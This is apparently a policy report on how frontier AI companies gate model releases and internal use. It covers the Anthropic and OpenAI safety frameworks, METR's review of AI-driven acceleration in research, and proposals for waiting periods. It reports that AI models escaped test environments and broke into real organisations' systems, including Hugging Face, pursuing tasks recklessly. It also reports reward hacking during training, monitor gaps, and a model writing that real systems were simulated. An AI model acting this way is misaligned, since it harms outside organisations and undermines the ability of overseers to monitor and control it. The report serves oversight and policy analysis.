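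The developer gains the most from a delayed public release. While the public waited for Argon, thousands of Google employees were using it, and its agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres. This gave Google useful experience with the model, but it was also a private benefit from a delay that Google justified on safety grounds.

There is a reasonable case for starting with large companies that maintain widely used software. A flaw in Linux or a popular browser affects millions of people who have never heard of Glasswing, and they all benefit when someone fixes it. This argument supports choosing a browser maker more than choosing a bank, which may use much of its access to protect its own systems. It also weakens as the stage goes on, because Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need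 the best security tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

Giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance each year of a thief or a dishonest employee misusing its access, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200 and over 99% with 650. The real rates are unknown, but this growing risk explains why the companies vet organisations before admitting them.

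A company cannot recall stolen weights. It can close a stolen account, but the intruder still knows about any flaws he found before the company noticed. OpenAI's plan therefore covers theft by outsiders and by its own employees, as well as monitoring of approved users.

Even with perfect security, a company can restrict only its own model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also expected open-source alternatives to keep improving. Attackers would have permanent access to any open-weight model with the same capabilities.

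The leading companies' models were already close in capability by the autumn. Google reported that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released the week before. On a test of repairing security flaws, Argon tied for first place. Neither test measures the ability to attack a system, which was the skill that worried Google, so Argon may have had a larger lead in that skill.

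Competition of this kind limits how long a restriction is useful, but a few months can still matter. If a developer repairs a flaw in May and users install the repair, those users are protected from an attacker who gets a model in November that can find the flaw. Knowing about the flaw six months early doesn't help if it is still unrepaired. OpenAI's argument for admitting more defenders quickly is therefore stronger for those who can make or install repairs than for those who would only find more flaws.

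## What have frontier AI companies promised to do before each stage?

Most frontier AI companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy that names dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do if one of its models has them. Anthropic promised in its first framework to stop if the safeguards were not ready. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made at least part of their promises depend on what rivals do.

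### If-then commitments

A framework is meant to set out in advance what a company will do at a gate. The company names an ability that would be dangerous, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must wait to go further until it has strengthened its safeguards, for example by adding filters that block questions about weapons or by protecting the model's weights better.

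This is called an *if-then commitment*. A company that has just spent a lot of money training a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe, so it helps to have written the rule beforehand. People can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are decades away gives up very little by promising to take precautions once a model can help make one.

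If-then commitments are harder to get right than they look. A company needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has to know which safeguards would be enough for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and a stricter ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic hoped that its own staff would come to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024.

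### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not keep risks below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

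On paper this is a very strong promise, but it was voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, so a company could comply by setting a threshold too high to matter. The commitments did make frameworks common. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one by early 2026.

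### How the frameworks compare

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), and the August 2025 Risk Management Framework from xAI (now SpaceXAI). The dates matter because companies revise these documents often.

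| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberterrorism, loss of control |
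| **Thresholds** | Descriptions of four dangerous abilities or uses | High and Critical for each risk | "Critical capability levels" for most risks | Moderate, High and Critical, by how far a model enables a specific attack | Benchmark scores |
| **When tests occur** | For major public releases, with a wider risk report every 3–6 months | Before external release of a frontier model | Regularly, to give early warning | During development and before release | Before deployment |
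| **Does internal deployment count?** | Yes, if an internal model adds significant new risk | Mainly at Critical, which requires safeguards during development | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Partly, since access to a High model is limited to the research team | The score limits are for deployed systems |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from a safety group | Company governance bodies | A leadership team | Staff designated as "risk owners" manage each risk |
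| **What permits an exception** | No duty to delay unless Anthropic is well ahead or all close rivals are careful | A rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | Some protections may depend on other developers adopting them | A model is Critical only if it "uniquely" enables an attack | Expected benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark shows |

The thresholds differ most in how much room they leave for judgement. xAI's are the clearest. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. But the honesty threshold would allow a model that lies 49% of the time, and the refusal rate is weak evidence of what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

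Meta's exception is part of its threshold. A model meets the threshold only if it uniquely enables an attack, so it does not qualify if attackers could do the same thing with another company's model. Under this rule, two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model as the reason its own falls below the threshold.

Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers and dropped all mention of cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Six weeks later, Anthropic made its best-known decision to limit a release, that of Claude Mythos Preview, over cyber risks, for which its policy set no threshold.

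### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates a model *High* for a type of risk if the model could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and *Critical* if it could create a new one. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For AI self-improvement, a High model would help each OpenAI researcher as much as having a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model would be that OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. For cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time in September 2026.

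Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI itself decides whether that specification is adequate.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides. It can reject the group's advice, or act without the group so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse leadership's decision. At a nuclear plant's hold points, by contrast, the operator cannot continue until the reviewers have accepted the results.

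OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI says it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions narrow the clause, since OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released something, not because it expects a release. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, at a time when it is losing customers to a less careful competitor. If one company relaxes its safeguards somewhat, its release can also become the next company's reason to do the same.

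Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a security incident and early signs that Astra was close to Critical. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This requirement would apply during training, well before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

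### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it said the ASL system would require it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

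The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

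Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It had recently missed the old deadline by three days. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

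Each of these changes has a decent reason behind it. Fixed tests go out of date, and a good argument can include evidence that a checklist would miss. But it is much easier to tell whether a company ran a particular test on time than whether its argument was good enough.

### The revision just before ASL-3

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic released version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The company first activated ASL-3 eight days later, for its new model Claude Opus 4.

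The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people inside the company working for a government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a *jailbreak* (a way of getting round the model's refusals) than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights.

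The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but weaker if the thief posts them online, because many people would then have a model without safeguards.

The timing was also a problem. An if-then commitment is tested when the company reaches the threshold and finds out whether its safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic changed the standard the week before, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old one or, if not, whether it would have delayed the model.

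### What replaced the pause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The first category is fairly modest. Anthropic will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, publish its plans and report on its risks. The measures in the second category are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use a stolen or jailbroken model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security good enough to stop government hackers.

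It added two kinds of public document. The first, a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched a set of ambitious security research projects listed in the first roadmap. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it also finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, after comparing the system with the outside hackers it pays to find them. The roadmap seems to lead to finished work, though on goals that Anthropic chose because it thought they were achievable.

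Anthropic publishes *Risk Reports* every three to six months to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) closely resembles a safety case. The chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims, with an argument for each. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model family being assessed.

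These reports are a weak gate, because some can come after the decision they explain. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. "Highly capable" roughly means able to dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions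 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The second promise's condition is hard to meet even when most companies behave well. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each one independently, it would have such evidence about all four only 24% of the time. The first promise may not apply either, because Anthropic expects rivals to catch up quickly.

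Anthropic's promise is milder when a competitor adopts one clearly better safeguard. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard if the cost is similar, but won't necessarily delay anything.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on all the developers. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

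Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not work as expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took the precautions anyway, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade governments or other companies to do the same.

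Some of the higher levels also looked impossible for a company to reach alone. The research institute RAND says stopping top-priority attacks by the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause.

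Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

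### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics say that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the old policy. In the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one recalls that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, described the RSP as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Participants disagree about whether Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, had been more careful. One finds his comments consistent over time, but another points out that he wrote a report advocating if-then commitments.

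Anthropic can correctly reply that the policy always allowed revisions and that the exception was in the text. But most people do not read footnotes, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The footnote also describes a specific situation, in which a competitor has reached or is about to reach a threshold without adequate protection. Anthropic did not say this had happened, but removed the promise because it expected to face that kind of situation later.

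So the charge seems fair as a complaint about what Anthropic led people to believe. The claim that Anthropic violated the policy's text is harder to sustain, because Anthropic changed the rule through the policy's own procedure before the rule required a pause.

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied the details. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which it thought would leave it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in exchange. They prefer the third and point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

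They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning to the rest of the world, while a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. They also fear that companies that copied the original policy will now copy the retreat but not the new reports.

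Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without endangering its position. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap, or required the board to approve every release above some level of ability. Neither promise depends on what OpenAI or Google does. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should be lobbying harder for regulation.

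### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months and still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
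| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research, lets reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and limits fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 gave more power to people outside management. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

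### When has AI doubled the pace of research?

The threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. Anthropic would reach it if it had models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automation.

The second route requires the rate of progress to double, which the policy defines as two years' normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

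Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further. Anthropic decided that it would not be met if AI sped up research a great deal but other factors kept the overall pace the same. The threshold is intended for a self-reinforcing process that keeps accelerating, an idea that Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The August Risk Report, which covered the situation a week after that change took effect, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this finding with access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR used the private report's figures to calculate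 that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards saying that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 instead of 81, a smaller difference than anyone can measure in AI progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, since the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

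Using forecasts makes sense because measurements arrive late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and Anthropic kept some of them out of the public version of METR's assessment.

The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared a threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. It would have had strong reasons to avoid this if the declaration could have forced it to pause, but the consequences are smaller. Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and more reports. The company must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, but it has not said that any current model is one.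 In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

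## What checks apply while a model is used only inside the company?

Frontier AI companies use their newest models for weeks or months before outsiders can, and they design and run most of the checks for that period themselves. Rules in California, New York and the European Union require them to report on the risks, but none requires a regulator's approval before staff start using a model.

### Why an unreleased model can do harm

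METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that someone inside the company could misuse the model, the model could act against its developers' intentions, or a thief could steal its weights.

The work companies give these models adds to the second danger. According to *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, companies use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. A model that put a flaw into monitoring software, for whatever reason, would weaken a check on itself and its successors, an opportunity few customers could give it.

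Outsiders also learn about these models late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Staff were therefore using it by about 24 February, when nobody outside the company could ask how Anthropic was controlling it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

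Anthropic combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR published scores for some unreleased models in November 2026. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic had trained three of them: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Model 4 scored 178.6, compared with 172.5 for Mythos 5.1 and 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in late September.

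In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, which is hard to interpret in practice but is more than twice the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Because of this gap, outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress as well as the current level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate, but the internal models rule this out.

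### METR's study of Anthropic

METR got an unusually close look at this stage. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

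METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. The estimate depends a lot on the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
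| The same scores, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

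Outsiders must take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. That figure would have been valuable because safety work needs to speed up when the company does.

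Even so, METR could see things that the public could not. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Outside reviewers can catch such a difference, but METR had no power to stop anything, and Anthropic trained at least one new model during the review.

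### Accidents during testing

Companies test a model partly to decide whether their staff can safely use it, but the tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

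The models were attempting hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Their instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards it normally puts on released models to measure what the models could do without them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but four of the six repeated the same exercise against the same organisation. The rate therefore depends mostly on how many exercises had the error, and is a poor guide to the next batch of tests.

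The first search also missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious. The count excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently, which is important because the company's own model did much of the searching.

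Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January run. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The people running a test can think it succeeded if they check only the score.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is still high, and Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation.

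Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company made by the end of August. The company paused its hacking tests of unreleased models and moved the riskiest internal ones into better-isolated systems. A new monitor blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the test and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model exactly which systems it may access, and watch the run live.

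Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that the real systems were simulated.

### What the companies check

Some of Anthropic's checks come during training, before most employees can use a model. In February 2026 the company undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned task. In April, after producing new training tasks faster than its reviewers could vet them, it stopped changing the tasks for about a month to inspect them. It found problems with more than 10%.

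Once staff are using a model, Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring and restricted access. It isolates the most autonomous AI agents or has a second system screen their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code. It has cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which left a large gap in these measures.

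Google DeepMind's framework covers large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. This is a sensible place for a gate, but use of a model can spread gradually from a few researchers to the whole company, so someone has to decide when it has become large-scale.

Neither approach has a hold point like those at a nuclear plant. OpenAI's checks are also internal, though it has let outsiders test its monitoring of AI agents.

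### What companies must report

Maheshwari and colleagues compare two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

The two state laws and the EU code differ more in legal force than in content. The state laws are binding, while signing the EU code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a quarterly summary could cover several models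 that staff had already been using.

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. They suggest a single format that would satisfy all three sets of rules, with details about insider threats going confidentially to regulators. Reporting at that point would tie the report to the decision to use the model, though a company could still write a weak argument and go ahead.

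### A minimum wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a legal waiting period. A developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

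The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Otherwise, annawang argues, companies would submit fewer versions for testing to avoid delays.

Anthropic adopted a narrower version on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It may lengthen this wait later. It has also put off training its next model from November until at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), also calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

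Making researchers wait to use a new model delays their work by less than the length of the wait, because they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so a 14-day wait loses them 2.3 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect over successive models, using a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. In their projection, a 14-day wait for each model delayed the arrival of AI far more capable than humans by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days.

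Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. It is certainly weak as a speed limit and could be more useful as time for testing, but it is still short for that purpose. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU code, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. annawang expects the necessary time to grow, since some problems appear only when models work for long periods, remember earlier work or act in large groups.

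Anthropic's pledge also sets no standard that the model must meet by day 14, so the value of the wait depends on whether Anthropic would act on a bad result. A law could add a standard, but an auditor would still have to find out what the company did with the model during the wait, because the hash only shows which version the company registered.

### Only released models for AI research

Brinton's simpler proposal, also from November, would allow companies to use only publicly released models for research and development. The public would then see the models that were helping to build the next generation, and companies could still earn money from them. Brinton also thinks the rule would let the United States keep its lead over China, but accepts that it would not slow development enough by itself.

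*Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, warns that holding a model back from the public can be a mistake if the company keeps developing and using it internally, because this widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see. The rule would address this problem. Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models, which alone would widen the gap, but it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

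A model can be unsafe for public release but reasonably safe for internal research, or the reverse. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because strangers might use it to attack software, a danger that is much smaller among a few vetted researchers. A model that behaves well in a chat window may be more dangerous when it has access to the code that trains its successor. Under Brinton's rule, public release would count as evidence that a model is safe inside the company, where it has quite different permissions.

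Brinton's rule would also give companies a reason to release models early. A 60-day wait would delay a company with a dangerous model, but Brinton's rule would bar the company from using the model for research at all until release, so each week of extra safety testing before release would also hold up its research.

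## How did OpenAI take its first Critical-rated model from warning to release?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. It released the model 27 days later. In between, it held back some of the model's training, tightened security in its research systems and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework required part of this work, and OpenAI improvised the rest after some of its other models attacked real companies in July.

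| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | No safeguards during development, since no model had reached Critical |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and stopped any work on it that did not meet new security rules | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards |
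| 18 August | Described a two-week training pause and new rules for its research | Safeguards during development for a Critical model, but not for weaker ones |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | Adequate safeguards, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | A decision on whether the model met the threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, first to selected organisations | Safeguards that the company's leadership considered sufficient |

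### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models taking a difficult hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's staff said in August that its agents had been working together for months before the attack, and the company seems not to have noticed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

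OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the only level at which its framework required safeguards during development. Models below that level, though not Astra, had now attacked five organisations from inside a test. The threshold was therefore too high to protect outsiders during testing, even if it was suitable for release decisions.

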